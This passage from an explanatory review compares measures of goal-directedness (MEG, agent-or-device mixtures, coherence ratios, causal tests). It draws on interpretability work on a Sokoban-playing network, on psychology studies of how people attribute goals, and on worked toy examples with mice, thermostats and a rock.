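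Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used harder, standard levels and a network of the same design. Their classifier predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing a box's planned direction changed the network's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any alternative direction that didn't lead to an obvious dead end. Edits to the player's direction worked much less often, in 7.1% and 20.7% of cases on the same two measures.

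The network's size also makes a plain table unlikely. Its 1.29 million weights take up about 41 million bits at 32 bits each. In a level with 30 open squares, the player and boxes can be arranged in about 710,000 ways, so a table listing a move for each would take 1.4 million bits. The weights could hold tables for about 29 such levels, but the network also solves levels that weren't in its training data.

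### Does the network search?

A system can have a plan without comparing it with others. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore distinguish a plan, a sequence of future actions, from search, which is generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that their network didn't search. They found no sign that it stored a value for each plan, and the levels where extra time helped it weren't the ones where a standard search program had to examine more positions.

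Making the network wait six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without this wait, it often walked in a circle before touching a box, and its decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. The six-step wait removed about three quarters of the early circles. Scores based only on the policy miss this behavioural evidence of planning, because a table of moves for each position gives the same move however long it waits. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a system might use the time for something other than planning.

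Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out much of the mechanism. The network stores its plans in "path channels", grids of numbers laid out like the board. Each channel represents a direction, and a high number on a square means a box or the player will leave the square in that direction. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

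The network's weights extend a path one square at a time in the direction of the move, which is part of a model of the game. Walls produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it. If two routes from the same square compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

This looks more like search than the 2024 results did, because the network holds competing routes and selects one. But it doesn't seem to choose by adding up expected rewards. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1, yet the path channels don't record route length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first. The researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

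Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimiser", a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence is strong for this network, and they found the same main components in four others trained from different starting points. But the network's design suits the task unusually well, because it computes in repeated rounds and its memory is laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a more ordinary network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

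MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network might reveal its goals in a way that stays reliable when conditions change, though in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical. They also hope to combine the two approaches by calculating MEG with utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states. However, the Sokoban network's path channels largely determine its next move, so a flexible enough utility function over them could reward whatever the network does, and the score would again be high for almost any policy.

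## Human goal attribution as a benchmark

Xu and Rivera began to doubt their classifiers when they rated a taxi stuck in loops about as goal-directed as a working one. This doubt rested on the researchers' own intuition about the two taxis, as is common in this field. Ratings from many people who know nothing about the measure would be a fairer test, and psychologists have collected similar judgments since the 1940s.

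In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Most viewers described the shapes as characters who chased, fought and hid. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum note in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) that adults attribute minds to the shapes in such films even when told not to.

Infants seem to do something similar. In a 1995 study, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed one-year-olds a circle that jumped over a barrier to reach another circle. They then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, although the straight path was new to them. This suggests they expected the circle to take the efficient route to its goal. Liu and Spelke (2016) report that six-month-olds already expect agents to keep their effort low.

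### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues turned this expectation of efficiency into a calculation. Their participants watched a dot move around a board of 17 by 9 squares with a wall in the middle and up to three marked goals. The model assumes that each straight step costs 1 and each diagonal step √2 until the dot reaches its goal, and that the dot follows a Boltzmann policy. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal. The researchers call this inverse planning, and compared four versions:

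- **Fixed goal.** The dot has one destination, so the model can explain a detour only as a mistake.
- **Changing goals.** After each move, there is a probability γ that the dot picks its goal afresh.
- **Subgoals.** The dot may want to pass through some other square on the way.
- **Last move.** The goal is probably whatever the dot has just moved towards. This is the simple rival, and it is the same as the changing-goals model with γ = 1.

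In the first experiment, 16 participants saw 99 clips that stopped partway along a path and rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 saw whole paths and rated which goal the dot had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched up to four complete journeys by the same dot and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. One route was direct, and the other passed through a square where the dot might have been stopping on purpose.

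The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average ratings. Baker and colleagues used cross-validation so that models with more adjustable parameters wouldn't have an unfair advantage.

| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goals | Subgoals | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal so far | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
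| Route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The last-move model does surprisingly well in the first two rows, because on most clips the dot's latest move points to the same goal as its whole path. The models' predictions differ on a few clips where the wall has a gap. When the dot goes around the wall, it can end up equally well placed for goals A and B, but a dot heading for B from the start would have gone through the gap. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B in this case, while the last-move model gave them about equal probabilities.

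In the third experiment, participants inferred a subgoal more readily when the detour was longer and when the dot passed through the same square from several starting points. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goals model could explain each detour as a change of goal, but that explanation gave no basis for predicting the same detour next time.

People seem to use different ideas of a goal for different tasks, so a measure that allows only fixed goals may differ from their judgments for that reason alone. The instructions may also affect those judgments. The best-fitting γ was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second, where the best-fitting β was also lower. Baker and colleagues suggest that the lower β may be partly due to the second experiment's instructions, which said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go.

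### Three moves in a corridor

A small example shows how the models update. A mouse stands in the middle of a long corridor, with cheese at the left end and a nut at the right. Each step costs 1, so a step away from the goal costs 2 more in total than a step towards it, because the mouse has to walk back. With β = 0.55, the mouse steps towards its goal 75% of the time. An observer who starts at even odds sees it go right, right and left. The probability that it wants the nut is then:

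| Move | Fixed goal | Changing goals (γ = 0.25) | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Right | 90% | 87% | 75% |
| Left | 75% | 54% | 25% |

With a fixed goal, each step to the right triples the odds and each step to the left divides them by three. With changing goals, the observer also moves a quarter of the way back to 50% before each new step, so older moves count for less. (In Orseau and colleagues' version, the chance of a change shrinks as the run goes on.)

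After three moves, the observer who assumes that the mouse has a fixed goal, either the nut or the alternative, is 75% sure that it wants the nut. The three moves have a probability of 0.094 under this fixed-goal model and 0.125 if a coin toss decides each move. Someone who started at even odds between these two explanations should now be only 43% sure that the mouse has a goal.

In the last-move model, the mouse picks a new goal before each step, so its past moves don't help predict the next one. The model therefore gives every step a probability of 0.5, the same as the coin. This probably explains why, in the first maze experiment, the last-move model matched people's ratings almost perfectly but gave the paths the lowest probability of the four models. So a model can agree with people about which goal a system has and still predict the system's behavior poorly. MEG and the agent-or-device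 comparison measure how well a model predicts behavior.

The maze experiments therefore can't validate a goal-directedness score. Participants were told they were watching intelligent aliens, and in the first experiment that each alien was heading for a goal. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that in real life people often have to work out whether something is an agent, and they outline a two-level model of how people do this. The upper level classifies a movement as intentional, animate but unintentional, or inanimate, and the lower level identifies a particular goal or mechanism. The agent and device mixtures have much the same structure.

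### When people see an agent

Psychologists have studied this other question mostly by asking whether a moving shape looks alive. Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, showed people a single moving object and varied what was around it. A stationary dot on the object's path made the object look more alive than the same dot placed elsewhere, apparently because the object seemed to react to it. The object looked less alive when it hit a small rectangle that seemed to explain its change of course. Looking alive is not the same as having a goal, but they conclude that people judge something to be animate partly by crediting it with some minimal mental capacity.

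The collision result fits the agent-or-device comparison well. Hitting the rectangle explains the change of course mechanically, so the change is no longer evidence of a goal. MEG has no mechanical hypotheses, so the observer would have to notice the collision and stop counting the turn as a choice. People's mechanical explanations can be physically inaccurate, though. According to *motion context and animacy*, larger changes of speed and direction normally make a dot look more alive, but not when the dot has just touched a rectangle, even if it leaves in a direction that a real bounce wouldn't produce.

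*Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* reviews evidence that people treat a new object as an agent if it picks one of two targets, goes around an obstacle on its way to a target, or responds to what another object does. They don't if it moves by itself but at random.

Chasing is harder to detect because the observer doesn't know in advance which object might be chasing which. Five objects form 20 possible pairs of hunter and prey, and ten form 90. *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (2024) proposes that people first search the whole scene for movements that look goal-directed and then examine a few candidates more closely. A Bayesian observer model with realistic limits on attention and memory accounted for how well people spotted the "wolf" chasing a "sheep". A score computed over every pair could therefore detect a chase that most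 people miss.

Efficiency has a less obvious effect. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, showed 128 adults a cartoon character called Tim, who repeatedly jumped and slid left or right. For 26 of them, the scene also contained coloured balls and boxes, so that Tim seemed to be sorting the balls. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. All 128 said that Tim's actions were intentional, but they disagreed about the goal:

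| What Tim intended | With balls and boxes | Empty space |
|---|---|---|
| Something in the surroundings | 100% | 32% |
| The movements themselves | 0% | 49% |
| Nothing | 0% | 2% |

(Some people in the empty-space group gave more than one answer, and others said that Tim was dancing, exercising or the like.)

Among people who saw the empty scene, about 84% of those who thought the movements were the goal expected the left-right pattern to continue, compared with 58% of those who inferred some outside goal. In the group with balls, 92% expected Tim to put the last ball in the matching box, although this broke the pattern.

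So people do accept something like the made-to-measure reward, which rewards a system for doing exactly what it does, but they seem to use it as a last resort. Schachner and Carey explain this with Bayes' rule. There are so many possible patterns of movement that each one has a tiny prior probability. Suppose an observer splits their belief equally between two classes of goal, four objects to reach and 256 patterns of four moves. Each object then has a prior of 1/8 and each pattern 1/512. If an object and a pattern explain the movements equally well, the object is 64 times as probable. A pattern can still be the most probable goal if no object fits the movements.

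A measure that allows only goals about outcomes would give a low score to Tim when he had no balls to sort, and to someone who jogs for the sake of jogging. But almost everyone who watched Tim thought he was doing something on purpose. Some viewers might also say that the circling system on the balloon grid, which counted as a device, was patrolling or dancing.

The maze results suggest that people often see a sudden turn as a change of goal. They don't show how many changes a path can have before people stop seeing an agent. A path with a new goal at every step would look just like a random one, so there must be some limit.

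### Why people may be wrong

Tim had eyes and a human name, which may have had as much effect as his movements. In a second experiment, Schachner and Carey showed him asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path. All 30 viewers said he didn't intend to move that way, and none thought the movements were his goal. But people will usually name an intention if the question presupposes one, and when asked what Tim's intention was, 27 of the 30 said it was to sleep.

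The effect of appearance can also depend on movement. Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020) compared triangles with stick figures in *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*. People attributed more intention to the triangles when the shapes moved as if responding to each other's thoughts. But when the shapes moved at random, people attributed more intention to the stick figures. A measure computed from the policy would give a triangle and a stick figure the same score if they followed the same policy, which seems right in this case.

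People may also have a general bias towards seeing agents. Fields (2014) argues in *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* that infants develop this bias to recognise objects that have been out of sight for more than a few seconds, and that finding a mechanical explanation takes extra mental work. If so, raters will see agents more often when they judge quickly.

Expectations can change what people see. *Cues to intention bias action perception toward the most efficient trajectory* describes experiments in which participants watched a hand reach over an obstacle or across an empty space and then vanish. They touched the screen where they had last seen the hand, and their answers were biased towards the efficient path. Someone rating an inefficient path from memory may therefore be rating a more efficient path than the one they saw. Baker and colleagues avoided some of this bias by leaving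 a visible trail behind the dot.

Human ratings are still useful despite these biases, but a measure shouldn't be designed to reproduce every rating. For example, if people call a random walk purposeful because the agent has legs, the measure should not score it as goal-directed.

### Limited planners and tests for machines

In the maze models, every departure from a shortest route comes from noise, a new goal or a subgoal. But a mouse that can see only two moves ahead might walk into a dead end because it points towards the cheese. A model that includes this limit, as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does for limited attention, would predict the same mistake in every similar maze. A Boltzmann model could account for the mistake only with a lower β, which would predict more mistakes everywhere. People probably allow for such limits when they judge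 others, so they may rate this mouse as more goal-directed than MEG does.

Researchers have also turned the infant studies into tests for machines. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) tests whether a program can discern the goals, preferences and actions of others, and *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) applies a Bayesian model to that benchmark. In the infant studies, a longer look is a sign of surprise. The natural equivalent for a program that predicts moves is log loss, which should be higher for the jump over a missing barrier than for the straight path.

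A test like this could work for the goal models inside MEG and the agent mixture, which assign probabilities to moves, but not for the coherence ratio or the causal tests, which don't predict individual moves. Even a perfect result would mostly show that the model makes the right predictions about agents, not that the score is low for things that aren't agents.

### An experiment to test the scores

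Orseau and colleagues wrote that it would be informative to find out how closely their measure matches human judgments, but they didn't collect any. Neither did MacDermott and colleagues in their CliffWorld tests, or Xu and Rivera in theirs.

Experimenters could start with the balloon trajectories, which already have published scores. They could then add paths from programs they wrote, such as a planner that wastes 10%, 30% or 50% of its moves, a planner that changes goals once or several times, a wall-follower and a random walker. Each path should appear as a plain dot with a trail and no name or face.

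The participants would learn that some of the dots have a goal, some follow fixed rules and some move at random. They would then do three things, in this order:

1. Rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the dot has a goal.
2. See a changed board, and choose which of two routes the dot will take.
3. Describe the goal in their own words, if they think there is one.

The description comes last so that the question doesn't put the idea of a goal into people's heads before they give a rating.

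Every path should also appear on a board without balloons, to test the effect of context. The agent mixture would then have to include ordinary squares as possible goals. If there are 100 of them, each has a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/4, which reduces the evidence that the direct route to the magenta balloon comes from an agent by ln 25, or 3.2 nats, from 6.9 to about 3.6. If people judge paths in a similar way, their ratings should fall too, much as Tremoulet and Feldman's object looked less alive when the dot wasn't on its path.

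The experimenters could also test people's starting assumptions by telling half of them that 10% of the dots have goals and the other half that 90% do. Under Bayes' rule, the second group's log odds that a dot has a goal should be higher by ln 81, or about 4.4 nats, whatever path the dot takes.

Ratings stop at 100 while scores in nats can keep growing, so it would be best to compare how the two rank the clips. An advantage of 6.9 nats means a probability of 99.9%, and raters can't express the difference between that and 34 nats on a slider. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 30 points, 144 raters per clip would give a standard error of 2.5 points. The correlation between two random halves of the raters would show how much they agree, and therefore how closely a measure could be expected to match their ratings.

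A measure should also beat a simple cue, such as the share of moves that bring the dot closer to the nearest balloon. The last-move model's 0.96 shows that such a cue can easily look like a good theory when most clips are straightforward. The experimenters should therefore choose many clips on which the measures disagree with one another or with the cue.

When people and a measure disagree, the changed boards can help decide which is right, because the experimenters can run each program on the new board and compare its route with people's predictions. If people say that the wall-follower wants to explore the room but predict its route badly, the evidence favors a measure that classified it as a device. If they say that the circling dot is patrolling and correctly predict that it will return to its circle after a detour, the measure's list of goals was probably too short.

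## The same small policies under each measure

Researchers have mostly tested each measure on their own examples, so it is hard to tell whether two scores differ because of the measures or the environments. This section compares the measures on five mice in one very simple environment. Each mouse stands between two squares, sees cheese appear on the left or right with equal probability, and goes to one side. One mouse always goes to the cheese, one goes to it 80% of the time, one chooses at random, one always goes right, and one always avoids the cheese.

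MacDermott and colleagues published the first two MEG scores in the table. The other figures for the mice are new calculations from the published formulas.

| Mouse | MEG for the cheese, in nats per choice | Probability of an agent after ten trials | Coherence ratio | Agent under the causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always seeks | 0.69 | 0.77 | 2 | Only if it relearns |
| Seeks 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.65 | Undefined | Only if it relearns |
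| Chooses at random | 0 | 0.56 | Undefined | Only if it relearns |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | Only if it relearns |
| Always avoids | 0.69 | 0.77 | 2 | Only if it relearns |

### How the figures come about

MEG depends here only on how often a mouse gets the cheese. The random mouse and the one that always goes right both get it half the time, which is the chance rate, so both score 0.

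For the agent-or-device comparison, suppose the cheese appears five times on each side. The agent mixture contains two equally weighted goals, getting the cheese and avoiding it, and averages over every error rate ε from 0 to 1. The device mixture has one count-based predictor for each position of the cheese. If a mouse goes towards the cheese a times out of five when it is on the left and b times out of five when it is on the right, then

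M_g = (a + b)! × (10 − a − b)! / 11!

M_d = [a! × (5 − a)! / 6!] × [b! × (5 − b)! / 6!]

| Mouse | Towards–away, cheese on left | Towards–away, cheese on right | M_g | M_d | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always seeks | 5–0 | 5–0 | 1/11 | 1/36 | 36/47 = 0.77 |
| Seeks 80% of the time | 4–1 | 4–1 | 1/495 | 1/900 | 900/1,395 = 0.65 |
| Chooses at random | 3–2 | 2–3 | 1/2,772 | 1/3,600 | 3,600/6,372 = 0.56 |
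| Always goes right | 0–5 | 5–0 | 1/2,772 | 1/36 | 36/2,808 = 0.01 |
| Always avoids | 0–5 | 0–5 | 1/11 | 1/36 | 36/47 = 0.77 |

A random mouse won't always produce such even splits. Its probability of being an agent averages 0.51 over all possible outcomes of ten coin tosses, and exceeds one half in about two thirds of them.

The coherence ratios are calculated over the four deterministic policies: seek, avoid, always go right and always go left. Suppose the observer draws one random reward for getting the cheese and another for missing it. Seeking is then optimal half the time and avoiding the other half. Each has a probability of 1/4 when policies are drawn uniformly, so each has a ratio of 2. Always going right and always going left are never optimal, so they have a ratio of 0. The definition in Xu and Rivera covers only deterministic policies, so two of the mice have no ratio.

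Under the causal test, a mouse is an agent only if it relearns when its moves have new effects. The random mouse could pass only if it stopped choosing at random when circumstances changed.

### Adding "be on the right" as a goal

The mouse that always goes right may have no interest in the cheese but a strong liking for the right-hand square. If the observer adds this goal, and gives each of the three goals in the agent mixture a weight of 1/3, the scores become:

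| Mouse | MEG before | MEG after | Probability of an agent before | Probability of an agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always seeks | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Seeks 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Always avoids | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes right now has the highest possible MEG score but only about an even chance of being an agent. MEG uses only the goal that fits best, while the agent mixture averages over all three, so

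M_g = 1/3 × (1/2,772 + 1/2,772 + 1/11) = 254/8,316, or about 1/33

The right-hand goal alone predicts the ten moves 3.3 times as well as the devices do, because it covers both cheese positions with one rule. Spreading the weight over three goals cancels almost all of this advantage. It also lowers the probabilities for the mice that seek or avoid the cheese, although their behaviour has not changed.

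The random mouse now ranks above the mouse that seeks the cheese 80% of the time. The random mouse's splits of 3–2 and 2–3 mean that it went to one side six times and the other four, which the new goal fits a little better than the old ones did. The difference is tiny, but it shows how little we can learn from ten trials about a mouse that makes mistakes.

With a wide enough class of goals, the measure can't distinguish between the mice. MacDermott and colleagues allow the target of a utility function to include things the agent can't affect, and recommend this for agents that receive instructions. If the target here includes the positions of both the mouse and the cheese, every deterministic policy has a utility function that fits it perfectly, and all four policies score 0.69.

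The coherence ratio behaves the same way. Xu and Rivera put an independent reward on every transition. There are four transitions here, so the best move when the cheese is on the left is independent of the best move when it is on the right, and every deterministic policy has a ratio of 1. If the agent mixture contains all four policies' goals with equal weight, all four mice have a 0.62 probability of being agents. So we have to decide whether liking one side counts as a possible goal before we ask which measure is correct about the mouse that always goes right.

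### The baseline

The random mouse has a MEG of 0 because MEG compares how well goals predict behaviour with how well chance does. In the agent-or-device comparison, chance isn't a separate hypothesis. An "agent" with ε = 1/2 chooses each action with probability 1/2, and so does a device whose counts are equal. The agent mixture assigns slightly less probability to behaviour that doesn't occur, because it has to learn only one error rate, while the device mixture has to learn a probability for each position of the cheese.

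This advantage grows with more data. After 100 trials with perfectly even splits, the random mouse has a 0.80 probability of being an agent. The odds are roughly the square root of T/(2π), where T is the number of trials, so after 10,000 trials they are about 40 to 1. With these mixtures, an observer who watches the random mouse for long enough will become almost sure that it is an agent.

That is a serious fault, but a simple remedy is to add "chooses at random" as a third hypothesis with the same prior as the other two. For the random mouse, this hypothesis then has a probability of 60% after ten trials and 87% after 100. The mouse that always seeks the cheese still has a 76% probability of being an agent after ten trials.

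Orseau and colleagues got the opposite result on the balloon grid, where they found that a random path was probably a device. One likely reason is that squares there differ in how many of the four moves are best. Random choice corresponds to an ε of 0.75 when one move is best and 0.5 when two are, so no single ε reproduces it. The best value they found was about 0.6. With one cheese and two moves, ε = 0.5 reproduces random choice exactly.

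The coherence ratio uses random policies as its baseline. Xu and Rivera describe these as a rough approximation to the device mixture, which they consider more elegant. They also worry that optimal policies may be too easy to tell from random ones, so that a classifier's ratings cluster near 0 or 1. They propose comparing the policies in stages. One classifier compares policies for sparse rewards with policies for dense rewards, another compares policies for dense rewards with random policies, and the observer multiplies the two ratios. This should help with the clustering, but not with the mouse that always goes right, because its ratio depends on which rewards the observer draws.

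### Mice that seek and mice that avoid

All four measures give the same result for the mouse that seeks the cheese and the mouse that avoids it. MEG does so because β can be negative, and the coherence ratio does so because a random reward is as likely to favour missing the cheese as getting it.

In the agent mixture, this happens because ε can be near 1, and an agent that wants the cheese but has such a high ε also avoids it. So the observer can be confident that the mouse has a goal but have no idea which of the two it is, however long they watch.

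Limiting ε to at most 1/2 solves this. The seeking mouse's probability of being an agent stays at 0.77, because both goals are on the list, but the goal of getting the cheese is now 2,047 times as probable as the goal of avoiding it. The limit matters more if the observer lists only "get the cheese". With any ε allowed, the avoiding mouse still has a 0.77 probability of being an agent. With the limit, its probability falls to 0.003, while the seeking mouse's rises to 0.87.

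The signed version of MEG also tells the two mice apart.

### Ten trials or a hundred

The MEG score per choice describes the policy, so more trials make the estimate more accurate but don't raise the true score. The posterior probability depends on the evidence the observer has seen. After one trial, it is 0.5 for every mouse. For the mouse that always seeks, it reaches 0.77 after ten balanced trials, passes 0.95 after 74 and is 0.96 after 100. For the mouse that seeks 80% of the time and makes ten mistakes on each side, it is 0.84 after 100 trials, barely above the random mouse's 0.80.

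A coherence ratio doesn't change with more trials either, because it is defined for a policy that the observer already knows. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a probability of 2/3 that the policy came from optimising a random reward. More trials leave that probability at 2/3, since "seek the cheese" is also one of the four policies that an observer might draw at random.

In the agent-or-device comparison, the probability that the same seeking mouse is an agent rises to nearly 1 because the device mixture includes no rule such as "go to the cheese". If the mixture instead consists of the four simple rules, each with an unknown error rate, this probability is about 0.67 after ten trials and never gets much higher.

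### What the mouse does and what it would do

The measures disagree most about a mouse with a fixed policy of always seeking the cheese. It has the highest possible MEG score, but it isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because it wouldn't adapt if its moves had different effects.

As on the ice, an observer can also give the other measures this kind of evidence. Suppose an experimenter rigs the floor after the first ten trials so that each move carries the mouse to the opposite side, lets the mouse practise until its behaviour settles, and then records ten more balanced trials. The agent mixture assumes the mouse knows about the rigged floor, and the devices can also react to it.

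| Mouse | MEG per choice over all 20 trials | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, always sought the cheese | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Relearns, always gets the cheese | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The frozen mouse gets the cheese in the first ten trials and misses it in the other ten, which is no better than chance. Using both floors therefore removes most of the disagreement with the causal test. The observer has to use them together, because on the rigged floor alone the frozen mouse misses the cheese every time and again has an unsigned MEG of 0.69.

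The causal test counts the mouse that likes the right-hand square as an agent if it relearns, because it will then start making the "left" move on the rigged floor. But if the observer's model includes the cheese and leaves out the mouse's position, the test could wrongly identify the cheese as what the mouse wants.

A more general worry applies to tests of this kind. Tugby, a philosopher, argues that if goals are properties of a system's behaviour, defining them seems to need counterfactuals, which are claims about what the system would do in other circumstances. He finds it hard to give such a definition without circularity, triviality or counterexamples, and he compares the problem with that of defining dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is fragile, though it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. Similarly, a mouse may want the cheese but be so frightened by a rigged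 floor that it stops moving, and the experimenter would then wrongly conclude that it wasn't an agent.

Behaviour under one set of conditions can also mislead. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that outside constraints may prevent a system from doing what it otherwise could. If someone blocks the left-hand square, a mouse that wants the cheese will go right every time. An observer who doesn't know about the block will give the mouse a 0.01 probability of being an agent.

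*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to look for mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal, rather than the mere appearance of a goal. This could distinguish a frozen planner from a frozen list of moves. The rigged floor can't do that if neither mouse can detect the change.

### Circles, walls, a thermostat and a rock

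The same causes explain the results for the more familiar examples. On the balloon grid, circling and wall-following both counted as devices because simple rules predicted them well and the goal of reaching any of the four balloons didn't. MEG with the balloons as targets would also be close to 0 for these paths if random movement would rarely reach a balloon either. Allowing a wider class of goals could raise both scores.

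It would raise them only modestly for wall-following. On a straight stretch of wall, three of the four moves keep the system beside the wall, counting the one that bumps into it. "Stay beside a wall" therefore predicts each move only about ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats, better than chance, and the maximum is 1.39 nats.

Circling has a coherence ratio of 0 if the rewards are on squares:

1. A move on an open grid can be undone, so at each square on the loop the system could go back instead of on.
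2. Going on is optimal only if the next square is worth at least as much as the previous one.
3. Applying this all the way round the loop leads back to the starting square, so the squares that it compares must all have equal value.
4. With random rewards, the probability of such a tie is zero.

A wall-follower that ends up circling the room has a ratio of 0 for the same reason. Rewards on transitions can make either path optimal because they can favour one direction.

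The thermostat is a harder case because, in this setting, it is equivalent to the mouse that always seeks the cheese. It has two readings, cold and warm, and two actions, heating and not heating, with one right action for each reading. After five cold and five warm readings, its probability of being an agent is 36/47, or 0.77. Its MEG for keeping the temperature near the setting is 0.69 nats per reading if the heater works reliably, and its coherence ratio is 2 if the rewards depend only on whether it succeeds. A frozen thermostat and a frozen mouse both fail the causal test.

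Orseau and colleagues wanted the thermostat to be a borderline case. It becomes one if the rule "if it is cold, heat", with an unknown error rate, has half the weight in the device mixture, which lowers the probability that the thermostat is an agent to about 0.6. The mouse would need a similar change to the device mixture.

People's intuitions about the thermostat also differ. Dennett considered it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, while *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* holds that most people wouldn't call it a true agent, because it merely reacts. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* lists four conditions for agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting one's outputs to one's inputs to pursue that goal. Whether a thermostat meets them depends on the observer's frame of reference. The mouse and the thermostat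 have the same policy, so anyone who thinks the mouse clearly has a goal and the thermostat clearly doesn't must be relying on something they know about mice.

The rock that blocks a pipe can look like an agent if the observer sees only one pipe, but less so if the observer sees several. Suppose the observer sees ten pipes and wrongly believes the rock can stay or move. Staying stops the water in five of them, and moving would stop it in the other five. The rock stays every time, so its counts are the same as those of the mouse that always goes right, and it gets the same MEG of 0 and the same 0.01 probability of being an agent.

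### Which intuitive verdicts each measure reproduces

| Case and intuitive verdict | Agent or device | MEG | Coherence ratio | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always seeks: has a goal | Reproduces | Reproduces | Reproduces if rewards depend only on the cheese | Misses if the policy is frozen |
| Seeks 80% of the time: has a goal but makes mistakes | Reproduces weakly | Reproduces | Does not address | Misses if the policy is frozen |
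| Chooses at random: no goal | Misses unless chance is a separate hypothesis | Reproduces | Does not address | Reproduces |
| Always goes right: not after the cheese | Reproduces | Reproduces | Reproduces if rewards depend only on the cheese | Reproduces if the policy is frozen |
| Always avoids: has the opposite goal | Finds a goal, but not which one unless ε is limited | Reproduces in the signed version | Finds a goal, but not which one | Misses if the policy is frozen |
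| Circling: no goal | Reproduces with the balloons as goals | Reproduces with the balloons as goals | Reproduces if rewards are on squares | Reproduces |
| Wall-following: no goal | Reproduces with the balloons as goals | Reproduces with the balloons as goals | Reproduces if rewards are on squares | Reproduces |
| Thermostat: borderline | Reproduces only if its rule is a likely device | Misses, with the highest score | Misses, with the same ratio as the seeking mouse | Misses, because the answer is no without its designers and yes with them |
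| Rock in a pipe: no goal | Misses with one pipe, reproduces with several | Reproduces if the rock has only one option | Does not address, because only one policy is possible | Reproduces |
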